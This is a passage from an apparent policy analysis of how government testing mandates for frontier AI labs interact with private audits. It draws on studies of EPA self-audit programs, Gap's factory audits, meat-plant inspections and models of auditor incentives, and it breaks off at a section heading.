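Nobody could repeat either study on frontier AI labs, because there are too few of them. Only six companies attended the December meeting on the White House accord, and most of the pressure on them arrived at about the same time, so comparing each lab before and after a new rule wouldn't isolate the rule's effect. It would also be easy to repeat the mistake in the example above by studying only the labs with public safety incidents, which had already attracted the most government attention.

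The incentive to report also differs. The EPA's Audit Policy offers companies a discount on fines they already expect to pay if caught. If a lab faces no fine for a dangerous flaw, it needs another reason to report it.

### What self-audits turn up

Even when enforcement encourages companies to report their own violations, the companies choose which ones to report. The EPA presented the number of disclosures as evidence that its Audit Policy worked, announcing that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. To assess how serious the disclosed violations were, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases from the EPA's ordinary enforcement.

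| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of reporting and record-keeping rules | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in cases the EPA decided itself, $527,236 in court cases |

The Audit Policy fines in the table are those the EPA proposed before any discount, so the discount doesn't explain the gap. Fines under the policy were generally lower even when companies broke the same rule. When a company failed to file required reports about certain toxic chemicals, the average proposed fine was $13,103 under the policy and $19,845 in the cases the EPA decided itself. For two other reporting rules, the average fine was higher under the policy.

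Three of the 137 cases also accounted for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 violations. In one of them, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of those violations, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Such failures can matter, because firefighters need to know what is in a building, but a count that treats a missing battery notice like a toxic leak is a poor measure of how much safer the public is.

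Pfaff and Sanchirico offer several explanations for why companies disclosed mostly minor violations. One comes from the way the EPA reduces fines. Suppose that a violation carries a fine F, of which a share x is the gravity component, and that the company thinks the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation without its help. If the company discloses, it pays F(1 − x). If it stays silent, it expects to pay pF. It does better by disclosing when

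x > 1 − p.

The total fine F drops out, so a larger fine doesn't by itself encourage disclosure. In GTE's case, the gravity component was $2.38 million and the part that recovered its savings was $52,264, so x was about 98%. Disclosing was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that has saved a lot of money by not installing pollution filters would have a lower x. If x is 40%, disclosing is worthwhile only if the factory thinks its chance of being caught is above 60%.

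This formula also implies that more government inspections should lead companies to disclose more violations. If the EPA raises the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, companies gain from disclosing violations with a gravity share between 70% and 90%, which they would previously have hidden. If serious violations tend to have lower gravity shares, these added disclosures should also be more serious than the earlier ones. That agrees more with *Coerced Confessions* than with Stretesky. Pfaff and Sanchirico had the breakdown of the fine for only a few cases, so they couldn't test the explanation properly.

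They also consider less innocent reasons for disclosing paperwork violations. A company might disclose hundreds of them to keep regulators away from a serious violation. It might also fear lawsuits, because people harmed by illegal emissions can sometimes use a disclosure in court, while a corrected reporting failure rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Reporting failures might also be cheaper to find.

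The record may make self-auditing look worse than it is. If a company found a serious leak and repaired it without telling the EPA, the public would benefit but the case wouldn't appear in the data. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that the EPA didn't need to require disclosure. It could instead reduce a company's fine to the extent that the company's investigation had helped the EPA detect the violation.

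For AI labs, counting findings is no better than counting audits. An evaluator that reports 40 errors in a lab's documentation has probably done less for safety than one that reports a single way to make the model help with a biological weapon. A lab that influences an audit's scope can also limit the audit to subjects where the lab expects to do well, just as companies chose what to disclose under the Audit Policy. Finding out whether a mandate has crowded out useful auditing would require weighing findings by severity and checking which subjects the lab had excluded.

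Outside auditors should have one advantage over self-auditors, since they don't pay the lab's fines. The comparison with EPA inspectors is still useful because it shows how to test private audits. If government tests of a model kept finding serious flaws while private audits of the same model found mostly paperwork problems, that would suggest the private audits were covering the wrong things or labs were limiting them. This test would require both the government and the private auditors to publish enough for their findings to be compared.

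### Ratings with and without penalties at Gap

The clearest evidence that threats work comes from a private company, Gap. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, studied 1,366 factories in 33 countries that made clothes for Gap between 2010 and 2019. Auditors, most of them Gap employees, visited each factory about once a year and checked for more than 700 kinds of violation, from missing protective equipment to blocked fire exits. A formula turned the violations into a score, and any factory that scored below a fixed threshold failed.

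Until mid-2016, when a factory failed an inspection, Gap's staff contacted it more often, advised it on how to fix the violations and followed up on its progress. They kept doing this afterward, but the managers who placed Gap's orders also began telling failing factories that they could lose the company's business. Factories usually got a second chance, though Gap dropped far more of those that failed twice in a row.

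Amengual and Distelhorst used regression discontinuity to compare factories just below the passing threshold with factories just above it. A factory that misses by one point is much like one that passes by one point, so if their later scores differ, the failing grade is the likely cause. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would be misleading, since the two groups differ in many ways. Factories couldn't easily aim for a score just above the threshold, because even the auditors didn't know the score until they entered the violations into a computer back at the office.

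The table gives the effect of failing on a factory's score at its next audit.

| Period and factories | Effect of failing, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Help only, 2010–2014 | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| Help only, 2015 to mid-2016 | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Help and threat, mid-2016 to 2019 | +11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |
| Help and threat, suppliers for under six years | +3.8 | −10.8 to 18.4 |
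| Help and threat, suppliers for six years or more | +25.9 | 9.6 to 42.3 |

With the threat in place, failing raised a factory's next score by 0.8 standard deviations and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass, whereas failing had made almost no difference without the threat. Nearly all of the effect came from factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years. They probably had more to lose, and long relationships hadn't made the cooperative approach work any better before 2016.

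Gap's own auditors might have scored factories more leniently when their colleagues were threatening those factories, so Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, a program of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group. Better Work's auditors arrive unannounced and generally don't know how Gap calculates its ratings. In these audits, failing raised the next score by 29 points once Gap had introduced the threat, but the estimate comes from only 38 audits and the plausible range is 6 to 53 points.

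The study covers one policy change at one company, and its weakest part is the comparison over time. Gap changed its scoring formula in 2015, so the precise result for cooperation comes from an older system. The estimate for the months just before the threat began is so imprecise that its interval includes 11.6, the effect found afterwards. New managers had also arrived, and the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh had put the whole industry under scrutiny. However, the result holds when Amengual and Distelhorst leave out factories in Bangladesh, and interviews with Gap's managers suggested that the threat was the only major change in what a failing grade meant.

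The improvement also had limits. Factories that failed an audit after the change averaged 0.8 violations of the most serious kind, then 0.2 at their next audit, when they still averaged 16 violations of all kinds. Some of the drop in serious violations would have happened anyway, because a factory that fails has often been audited on an unusually bad day. Amengual and Distelhorst expect factories to stop improving once they pass, in which case Gap would have to keep raising the threshold for further improvement.

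Gap had power over its suppliers that few AI overseers have over labs. It often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and it could take its orders elsewhere without going to court. If a nonprofit evaluator stops working with a lab, the lab loses some credibility but no revenue. A very large customer, an insurer or a government that buys AI systems would have power closer to Gap's. The result doesn't show how a lab would respond to a government fine, which it could contest in court for years.

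Labs also change faster than factories. A garment factory that fails an audit has six months or a year to fix the same building, and the next auditor checks for mostly the same violations. In that time, a lab may have replaced the model that failed, and evaluators may have replaced the test because it was too easy for newer models. A penalty for AI labs might therefore work better if it depended on something that outlasts a single model, such as how the lab protects its weights or whether it fixes the flaws that auditors report.

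### Why threats worked in one case and not the other

Short and Toffel found that commitments made under threat led to no improvement, while Gap's suppliers seem to have improved only when threatened. The difference may be in what companies had to do to avoid punishment. The EPA's threats led companies to promise to police themselves, which a company can do on paper by writing procedures that nobody follows. Gap's threat applied to the next audit score, which someone else would measure, so even a factory manager who didn't care about fire safety had to unblock the exits.

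Surveillance can also carry an implied threat. An EPA inspector who finds a violation can start a case that ends in a fine. Before 2016, Gap's auditors visited factories every year and told them what was wrong, but a bad result had few consequences. The study shows only that a failing grade and extra help added little to these visits. It can't show whether the visits themselves helped, because factories on both sides of the threshold received them.

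These explanations suggest that pressure on AI labs to hire auditors, such as the accord's December 31 deadline, may achieve less than pressure to fix what the auditors find. A lab can meet the deadline by signing a contract. A large customer or government agency could instead refuse to use a model until an auditor confirmed that the lab had fixed a particular flaw. The lab would then have to fix the flaw, but it would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. Gap's factories couldn't look for one, because Gap decided who audited them.

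## Why labs volunteer for audits and how governments respond

Gap's suppliers had to accept its auditors, but an AI lab can usually turn an auditor away, so it volunteers for an audit only if it expects to gain something. The lab might want to reassure customers and investors, learn about its own flaws, reduce its legal liability, prevent a new law or influence what the law requires. A government testing mandate strengthens some of these motives and weakens others. Voluntary oversight can also change how hard a government works, and the best evidence comes from factories and meat plants.

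A lab's stated motives are hard to check. Altman called the federal tests of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", and the heads of leading labs pledged in September 2026 to accept outside evaluations. They could have said this whether they wanted to find flaws, impress customers or please the government.

Looking at which companies volunteer is more informative. In 1991, through its 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA had no power to enforce these targets, and about 1,300 of the roughly 10,000 companies it invited took part. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied 325 manufacturers, about half of which had joined, to see what distinguished the volunteers.

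Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with many members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which Innes and Sam read as a sign that the companies hoped to head off stricter rules. There was weaker evidence that companies joined to avoid boycotts. Neither selling directly to consumers nor operating in states with strict liability for pollution made a clear difference. The program involved pledges rather than outside audits, but the results suggest that companies sometimes volunteer mainly with the government in mind.

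### What a mandate does to each motive

A lab that wants to learn about its own flaws may gain more from an audit once a mandate exists. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, a government test would find the flaw half the time, and the finding would delay the model's release by 30 days at a cost of $1 million a day. An auditor that examines the model first and finds 60% of flaws gives the lab a 9% chance of avoiding the delay, if the lab can fix the flaw in time. That chance is worth $2.7 million, so a $2 million audit would pay for itself even if the lab had no other use for it. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other examples below.)

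But the lab would want this audit to cover whatever the government tests. It might ask an auditor that used to look at other risks to do a practice run of the government's tests instead. And if the government shared its findings early enough to avoid a delay, the lab could learn about the same flaws without paying for an audit.

Audits can reduce liability by helping a lab show in court that it took reasonable care. A government testing mandate would make audits less useful for this if courts accepted the test as proof of reasonable care. If courts instead treated the test as a minimum, an audit of whatever the test didn't cover would become more useful. Some laws settle the question by granting or refusing legal protection. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was careful, so evidence of care is little help in court. This may be why strict liability didn't predict who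 joined the 33/50 program.

Insurers can also give labs a reason to accept audits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that insurers sometimes refuse to cover a company unless it follows certain practices. Insurers that cover cyberattacks, for example, may require extra proof of identity when employees log in. Insurers could require audits of AI labs in the same way. But the largest AI companies could avoid this by using captives, which are insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company. Trout therefore wants any insurance mandate for AI labs to exclude captives.

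A lab that accepts audits to help prevent a law loses that motive once the law passes. Suppose a law would cost each of six labs $50 million, and its chance of passing would fall from 60% to 40% if all six accepted voluntary audits. The audits would then be worth $10 million to each lab before the vote and nothing afterward, unless an even stricter law might follow. A decisive defeat for the law would also end this motive. The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* recounts that California's SB 1047, which would have required auditing, went through many revisions before the governor vetoed it. A lab that had accepted audits only because of that bill could have dropped them after the veto.

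Each lab may also rely on the others to accept audits. If each lab's audits contribute equally, one lab's decision to accept them lowers the chance of the law by about 3.3 percentage points, which is worth $1.7 million to that lab. The lab wouldn't pay $3 million for an audit for that reason alone, although the six labs together would gain $10 million from it. Even if five labs accepted audits, an accident at the sixth could still lead to the law.

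A lab that expects a law no matter what it does may accept audits to shape that law. It could offer its existing audits to officials as a model, hoping the law will require what it already does and its rivals don't. Innes and Sam describe a similar theory, in which companies cut pollution voluntarily to encourage standards that hurt their competitors. In their data, companies that spent more on research were somewhat more likely to join the 33/50 program, but those companies might have had cheaper ways to cut pollution. This motive is strongest while officials are still writing the rules. It could last longer for AI than for most industries, because tests go out of date quickly and officials will have to keep revising them.

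A mandate also gives labs a new reason to volunteer for audits, which is to prove compliance. An audit that costs $3 million but was worth only $2 million to a lab becomes worthwhile if it also saves the lab $2 million in compliance work. A mandate seems most likely to end audits at labs that accepted them to prevent the mandate, and least likely to do so at labs that need the auditor's evidence to satisfy the government.

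### Standing out from other labs

A mandate's effect on audits that reassure customers depends on what customers learn from those audits. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to businesses adopting AI. To maintain sales, some AI providers have promised to cover their customers' losses without limit. An audit might provide some of the same reassurance more cheaply. Moreira Tomei and colleagues expect public audits and certificates to build trust with investors and regulators as well.

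Economists call an action a signal if it reveals a quality that others can't observe directly. A signal works only if companies that lack the quality would find it too difficult or expensive to copy. Toffel and Short (2008) explain in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that many voluntary programs fail this test. For its WasteWise program, the EPA assured companies that "the amount of time and money you invest is up to you", so joining revealed little about how a company treated the environment. Membership of another EPA program, Performance Track, revealed more because the EPA admitted only companies with good records.

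Suppose customers will pay a lab $10 million more if they believe it is careful, and they assume any lab without an audit is careless. An audit costs a careful lab $3 million and a careless lab $12 million, because the careless lab has to fix many flaws to pass. The careful lab gains $7 million by buying the audit, while the careless lab would lose $2 million, so only the careful lab buys it and customers can tell the two apart.

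Now suppose a law makes every lab pass this audit. The careless lab fixes its flaws, which is good for safety, but the careful lab no longer stands out. The careful lab could buy a deeper audit, perhaps of how its managers make safety decisions, for another $4 million. The same audit would cost the careless lab $9 million. Whether either lab buys it depends on how much customers still care about the remaining difference between them.

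| Extra amount customers would pay after the mandate | Careful lab's gain from the deeper audit | Other lab's gain from the deeper audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | −$2 million | −$7 million | Neither lab buys it |
| $6 million | $2 million | −$3 million | Only the careful lab buys it |
| $10 million | $6 million | $1 million | Both buy it, and it no longer distinguishes them |

A mandate can therefore end voluntary audits if it reassures customers, or lead to deeper audits if it leaves them worried. Their reaction may have little to do with how good the government's test is. If a superficial test reassures them, a careful lab has no reason to pay for anything better.

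The effect of a mandate also depends on its details. If careless labs pass the required test as easily as careful ones, customers learn nothing from a pass, and the careful lab can still use the original $3 million audit to distinguish itself. If the government instead publishes detailed scores, the careful lab can advertise a high score and may not need an auditor.

The American meat industry shows that voluntary audits can survive alongside compulsory inspection. Federal inspectors work inside meat and poultry plants while they operate, and plants pass about 98% to 99% of the routine sanitary checks, so it is hard to tell plants apart by their government results. Government inspection clearly hasn't satisfied retailers including Walmart, Costco and Kroger, which also require their suppliers to obtain private food-safety certificates. The retailers may want these certificates for reasons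 other than telling plants apart, such as protecting themselves from lawsuits.

Wang (2023), in *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, examined how well two of these certificates, the Safe Quality Food (SQF) program and the British Retail Consortium (BRC) standard, indicate a plant's food safety. Plants with better ratings did better on government sanitary checks, but the ratings didn't predict whether their products passed tests for dangerous bacteria. Plants gradually improved on the government checks after their first SQF audit, but not after their first BRC audit. Wang suggests that good BRC grades might be easier to get, so that plants use them as a convenient signal without changing much, though the two certificates may also have attracted different kinds of plants.

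Plants also seemed to improve before a scheduled audit and get worse afterward, but these estimates were imprecise. So customers who require audits can sustain voluntary auditing, but the audits may not be rigorous. An AI lab's customers would have to know enough about the audits to reject one that was too easy to pass.

### When companies volunteer, inspectors ease off

The EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find and disclose their own violations, also affected government inspectors. Toffel and Short followed 688 facilities that had disclosed violations and so committed themselves to regular self-audits. They compared them with more than 19,000 facilities that hadn't disclosed, each in the same industry as a disclosing facility and with an identical record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They looked at how often regulators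 inspected each facility under the Clean Air Act and, where they had the data, how often it accidentally released toxic chemicals, for example when a tank ruptured.

This table shows the change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities that didn't disclose.

| | All facilities | Clean record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, not statistically significant |
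| Government inspections | −17% | −23% | No detectable change |

The EPA hadn't promised fewer inspections, and its formal position was that self-audits don't replace them. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag". In practice, regulators inspected less often only at facilities with clean records, which were also the only ones where accidents clearly fell. If the inspectors used the time they saved to visit riskier facilities, this crowding out of inspections probably made the public safer.

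This result warrants caution. The difference in accidents between facilities with clean and poor records was only marginally significant. Facilities report their own accidental releases, so one that expects fewer inspections might report fewer accidents without having fewer. A new manager might also start disclosing violations and replacing old tanks at the same time, in which case accidents would have fallen even without the self-audits. Matching facilities by their past records can't rule that out.

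The reward may also weaken self-audits over time. Short and Toffel's 2010 study found that facilities kept their commitments better when regulators watched them closely. If regulators respond to a commitment by watching less closely, the facility has less reason to keep it. The 2008 study reports an average over the years after disclosure, which could hide a gradual decline.

The 33/50 program had a similar effect on inspectors. The EPA said it would neither ease enforcement for companies that joined nor single out those that didn't for scrutiny. But Innes and Sam found that participation reduced the annual chance of an inspection by 26% by 1995, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. These reductions were a reward for joining, separate from any effect of lower pollution. Inspections didn't fall in the first year, perhaps because the EPA was giving companies technical help that involved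 some oversight.

Inspectors may have shifted their attention to other companies rather than reduced their total effort. The share of participants' facilities inspected in a given year fell from 32.3% before the program to 30.2% during it, while the share for nonparticipants rose from 25.4% to 28.2%. These averages don't account for differences between the companies, but they suggest that part of the gap came from more inspections of nonparticipants.

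It is less certain whether the companies had earned lighter treatment. Innes and Sam estimate that the program cut participants' emissions by more than 45% of their earlier level, mostly in the first year. They also cite a study that found a reduction of less than 19%, and another that argues the effect disappears after accounting for trends over time, which would mean regulators rewarded companies only for promising to cut emissions.

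Pressure from activists had mixed effects on government inspections. Regulators inspected less often in states with more Sierra Club members, but more often in industries that faced boycotts. Innes and Sam interpret the first result as government relying on environmental groups to police companies. An AI evaluator that quietly helps a lab fix its flaws might likewise lead the government to scrutinize labs less, while one that publishes an alarming result might lead it to scrutinize them more.

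### Lawsuits against meat plants

Lawsuits are another way for private parties to pressure a company, and they may also lead regulators to do less. Wang identified 17 private lawsuits against meat and poultry companies from 2012 to 2017, about food safety, misleading labels or the treatment of animals. The lawsuits affected 122 of the 6,394 plants in the data. Inspectors have a schedule of routine tasks and can add others when they see a need, so Wang measured how closely they were watching by the share of tasks they added.

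About four months after a lawsuit, inspectors were doing a smaller share of additional checks on the issue in dispute, such as labeling. The drop may have been brief. The plants' compliance didn't change significantly, so there is no clear evidence that the companies compensated for the reduced government checks. The outcome was worse than under the Audit Policy, where safety seems to have improved at the facilities that regulators visited less.

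The evidence is thin, though. Wang could trace only four of the lawsuits to particular plants. For the rest, Wang treats every plant the company owned as a target, including plants unrelated to the complaint. Inspectors add tasks partly to follow up on problems, so the extra checks may have declined because the problem that led to the lawsuit was over. The checks related to each lawsuit showed no unusual trend beforehand, which makes this less likely, but 17 lawsuits are too few to settle the question.

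A government can also increase one kind of oversight while reducing another. Wang cites a study of the Clean Water Act by Langpap and Shimshack, who found that lawsuits by private citizens led regulators to monitor companies more but punish them less. Similarly, a government might respond to a worrying private audit by testing the model itself, then leave punishment of the lab to customers or courts.

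Applying this to AI labs takes some care. The EPA could send its inspectors to thousands of other facilities, but there are only a few frontier labs. An agency that skips a test at one has few other places to use the time, and may miss its only chance to examine an important model. The EPA could also use years of inspection records to decide which facilities to trust. A lab's record with its previous model is a weaker guide to the next one, which might have abilities that no earlier model had.

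A testing mandate could limit this crowding out by requiring the government to test every new frontier model, even if the lab has passed private audits. But the agency might still make its tests less thorough when it trusts the lab's auditor. To prevent that, the law would have to specify what each test must cover.

### Could private oversight weaken the state?

The studies of factories and meat plants measure how often inspectors visited over a few years. Some people who work on AI policy worry about a slower effect. If private bodies take over AI oversight, the government may never hire the staff or gain the experience to do it itself.

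Much of this debate concerns a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. Under his plan, as described in the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, the federal government would oversee the system and license private organizations to evaluate and certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. Certification would protect them from tort liability (legal responsibility for harm they cause), but the private organization could revoke the certification at any time.

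Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, thinks private bodies could in theory handle AI as an ordinary consumer technology, while the government has a strong but narrow mandate for anything more dangerous. But nobody can draw a clear line between current commercial models and future dangerous ones. To recognize a dangerous model, a government agency would have to study the commercial ones, repeating much of the private bodies' work. Leicht worries that the government will have less reason to build its own ability to study models if private bodies already deal with the most urgent questions.

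By this argument, a government test that repeats an auditor's work is useful because it trains the government's staff and shows them what current models can do. In the earlier examples, such a test seemed mostly a waste because it finds few new flaws. But even if it finds nothing the auditor missed, it could be worth the money when a more dangerous model arrives.

Ball replies in Hyperdimensional's *on private governance* that his plan leaves plenty for the government to do, including strengthening the country's cyberdefenses and making sure it has enough data centers, chips and energy. Most of this work wouldn't teach officials how to test a frontier model, though cyberdefense might, because defenders need to know what kinds of attacks AI systems can carry out.

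Others defend private oversight because they think it works better. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) argues that it can be more agile and more accountable than experiments by US states, provided that companies compete and the government supports it with measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under flexible supervision. This is mainly an argument against leaving the job to individual states. It doesn't address the worry about federal capacity, and sandboxes also need competent officials to run them.

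Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, takes seriously the worry that private oversight could crowd out public regulation, but argues that the two can also support each other. When companies know that the government might step in, they have a reason to keep private oversight strict. The government and private bodies can pool their data on accidents. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety standard or technology and then lobbied the government to require it, as happened with the airbag.

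Trout's own proposal relies on a threat of this kind. Frontier labs would have to insure themselves against certain catastrophes, and policymakers would encourage them to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power companies eventually did. If the labs didn't cooperate, the government would force the insurance industry to offer the coverage, probably at a much higher price.

A threat like this works only if the government could carry it out. Suppose a licensed auditor would earn an extra $2 million by being lenient, but would lose a license worth $10 million if the government noticed. The auditor stays strict as long as it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the government loses some of its testers and the chance falls from 40% to 25%, the audits stay just as strict, and officials may conclude that the staff weren't needed. If a second round of cuts lowers the chance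 to 15%, the auditor can expect to profit from being lenient. By then the government may have too few experts to notice that the audits have become worse, or to replace them with its own tests.

The government would have a role even if private auditors were always honest and more skilled than the government. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* separates the technical problem of testing AI systems, for which private bodies have the knowledge and flexibility, from the question of which risks society should accept. If industry regulates itself, private companies answer that question for everyone else. An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but has no public authority to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

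## How a mandate affects the supply and quality of auditors

Government testers and private auditors recruit from the same small group of people who know how to examine a frontier AI model, so a government testing mandate can at first leave private auditors with fewer qualified staff. Over several years, it can increase the supply of auditors, because compulsory audits give auditors a steady income, which pays for training and better tests. Whether the extra auditors do good work depends mostly on who chooses them, who pays them and who checks their work.

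### More work for the same few experts

An auditor that works by invitation can't count on its income. Suppose a firm's staff costs $6 million a year and it charges $1.5 million for an audit. If each of six labs invites it every second year, it earns $4.5 million a year on average and loses money. If a law made every lab buy an annual audit and the firm won five of the six contracts, it would earn $7.5 million, leaving $1.5 million for new tests. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later examples.)

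Private demand could have the same effect without a mandate. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that big businesses may demand audits of the AI models they buy. For now, donors pay for some of the groundwork. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Its funders also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if auditing grew.

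Governments would need much more money than that to test models themselves. Stein and colleagues counted the staff who work on audits at US public bodies in several industries, then scaled the numbers to the US generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024.

| What the public body oversees | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
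| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Private firms audit company accounts, so the public body needs few people. Stein and colleagues think a public body that tests advanced AI directly would need hundreds, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They call this a first, rough estimate, as can be seen from the nuclear figure, which multiplies a staff of 40 by more than 30. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 called for 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission.

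If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, AVERI's $7.5 million would pay 25 of them for one year, while a government team of 300 would cost $90 million every year. *The Auditor*, on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would have spent $100 million a year on a program of licensed private auditors, though such a blog is weak evidence for a budget figure. It also argues that everyone qualified to examine a frontier lab either came from one or could work at one. If so, agencies and auditors have to compete with the labs' salaries as well as with each other.

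Suppose a mandate leads a government agency to hire 40 of the 100 specialists who work for private auditors. If the new demand for audits attracts 15 newcomers a year to private auditing, the private auditors will need almost three years to return to their old size, and labs could release several generations of models in that time. Rules that protect auditors' independence can make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction, which would temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing.

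A mandate can also use up the time labs set aside for outside testing. Suppose a lab is willing to hold a finished model for 45 days of testing and has one team of engineers to support the testers. If the NSA takes 30 days, the lab's usual evaluator gets 15. If the NSA then takes the 30-day extension that the Gottheimer bill would allow, the release is already late, and the evaluator probably won't see the model until after its release, even if it has more money and staff than ever.

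Overworked auditors also tend to find fewer problems. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food safety inspections by local health departments. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, so they would cite about 12% fewer on a fifth visit than on the first. They also cited about 5% fewer when a visit risked making them work late. Ibanez and Toffel checked that the inspectors weren't leaving cleaner places until the end of the day. An AI audit takes a team far longer than a restaurant visit, so the effect probably wouldn't be the same size. Still, a law that gave every lab the same audit deadline could create a similar rush, and staggering the deadlines would take little effort.

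Short-staffed auditors might instead give more of the work to AI agents, which may share the blind spots of the systems they examine. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, calculate that an internal audit with a human team and an agent from the same model family would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure follows from values they chose, including an assumption that 90% of the agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system. Shared blind spots would limit the agents even under a weaker assumption. If all systems in a model family miss the same 30% of faults, agents from that family will never find more than 70%, however many the auditor adds.

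### Paying auditors without knowing who is good

Money from a mandate could go to bad auditors as easily as to good ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that requires AI companies to work with private auditors but can't tell which auditors are good. The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies.

The auditors move first, and each decides whether to be good or poor. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its tools and staff cost more than its clients pay. A poor auditor never catches one and breaks even. In units of the good auditor's loss, a good auditor earns −1 and a poor auditor earns 0.

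Each company then sees which kind of auditor it has and decides whether to do safety work. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good. The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market, and one that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. If its auditor catches the violation, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, auditors and companies copy others who earn more.

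Bova and his co-authors focus mainly on what they call the dilemma zone, where companies left alone would cut corners although society would prefer them to be careful. A good auditor can deter them, but someone has to make good auditing profitable. If the government gives every auditor the same amount, a poor auditor's payoff is still 1 higher than a good auditor's, so the incentive doesn't change.

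The government could instead pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova and his co-authors call an "Adversarial Incentive". Or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any it discovers missed an unsafe company, which they call a "Vigilant Incentive". The table shows what each auditor earns when the payment is 1.2.

| What companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, clawback | Poor auditor, clawback |
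|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, low-quality auditors earn more than good ones whatever the companies do. Raising the bounty to 2 would help only briefly. A good auditor would then earn 0.2 as long as companies were unsafe, so some auditors would invest in quality. But their clients would respond by becoming safe, leaving the auditors with no violations to catch and a loss of 1. The auditors would then stop investing in quality, and the companies would become unsafe again. A good auditor mostly prevents violations, which the bounty doesn't reward. When Bova and his co-authors run the model, hardly any auditors invest in quality, and companies act as though there were no auditors.

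The clawback does better because of the last row. When companies are safe only if the auditor is good, a good auditor keeps its payment and a poor one loses it. Being good is worthwhile if the payment g satisfies

g > (extra cost of a good audit)/(1 − p²),

where p is the poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. With p at zero, the payment has to exceed 1. If poor auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, because poor auditors would lose their money less often.

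Even so, not every auditor becomes good. If companies get used to being safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so auditors become complacent and some companies start taking risks again. If companies are unsafe no matter who audits them, good auditors lose money. Bova et al. see an advantage in these losses, because they stop auditors from investing where they can't deter anyone, including cases where the risks are low and society would prefer faster progress. A government regulator with the same skill would deter more unsafe behavior than the private auditors, but it would also slow companies that posed little danger.

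### What the clawback requires

The clawback works only if the government can find out what auditors missed. In the model, it always does. Suppose we extend the model so that the government discovers only a share d of the unsafe companies that poor auditors miss. A poor auditor then keeps its payment more often, and g has to exceed 1/d times the extra cost of a good audit. If a good audit costs $1 million more than a poor one and the government finds half of what poor auditors miss, it has to pay more than $2 million per company. If it finds a tenth, it has to pay more than $10 million.

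So a government that cuts its own testing to rely on private auditors makes it more expensive to keep those auditors honest. Bova and his co-authors also conclude that government monitoring and private auditing are complements, because the clawback depends on officials who understand the newest AI systems. The earlier examples, in which the government's findings left less for an auditor to discover, omit this effect because they hold the auditor's skill fixed.

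The model's results may be too optimistic for frontier AI. In the model, paying auditors helps less with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and there are only a few frontier labs. Auditors might also refuse to join a scheme in which one missed flaw costs them a year's income. Because clients and donors notice dramatic discoveries, auditors can have an incentive similar to a bounty even if no government offers one. Bova and his co-authors warn that reputation systems can create this incentive, and that bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find.

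### When the lab picks its own auditor

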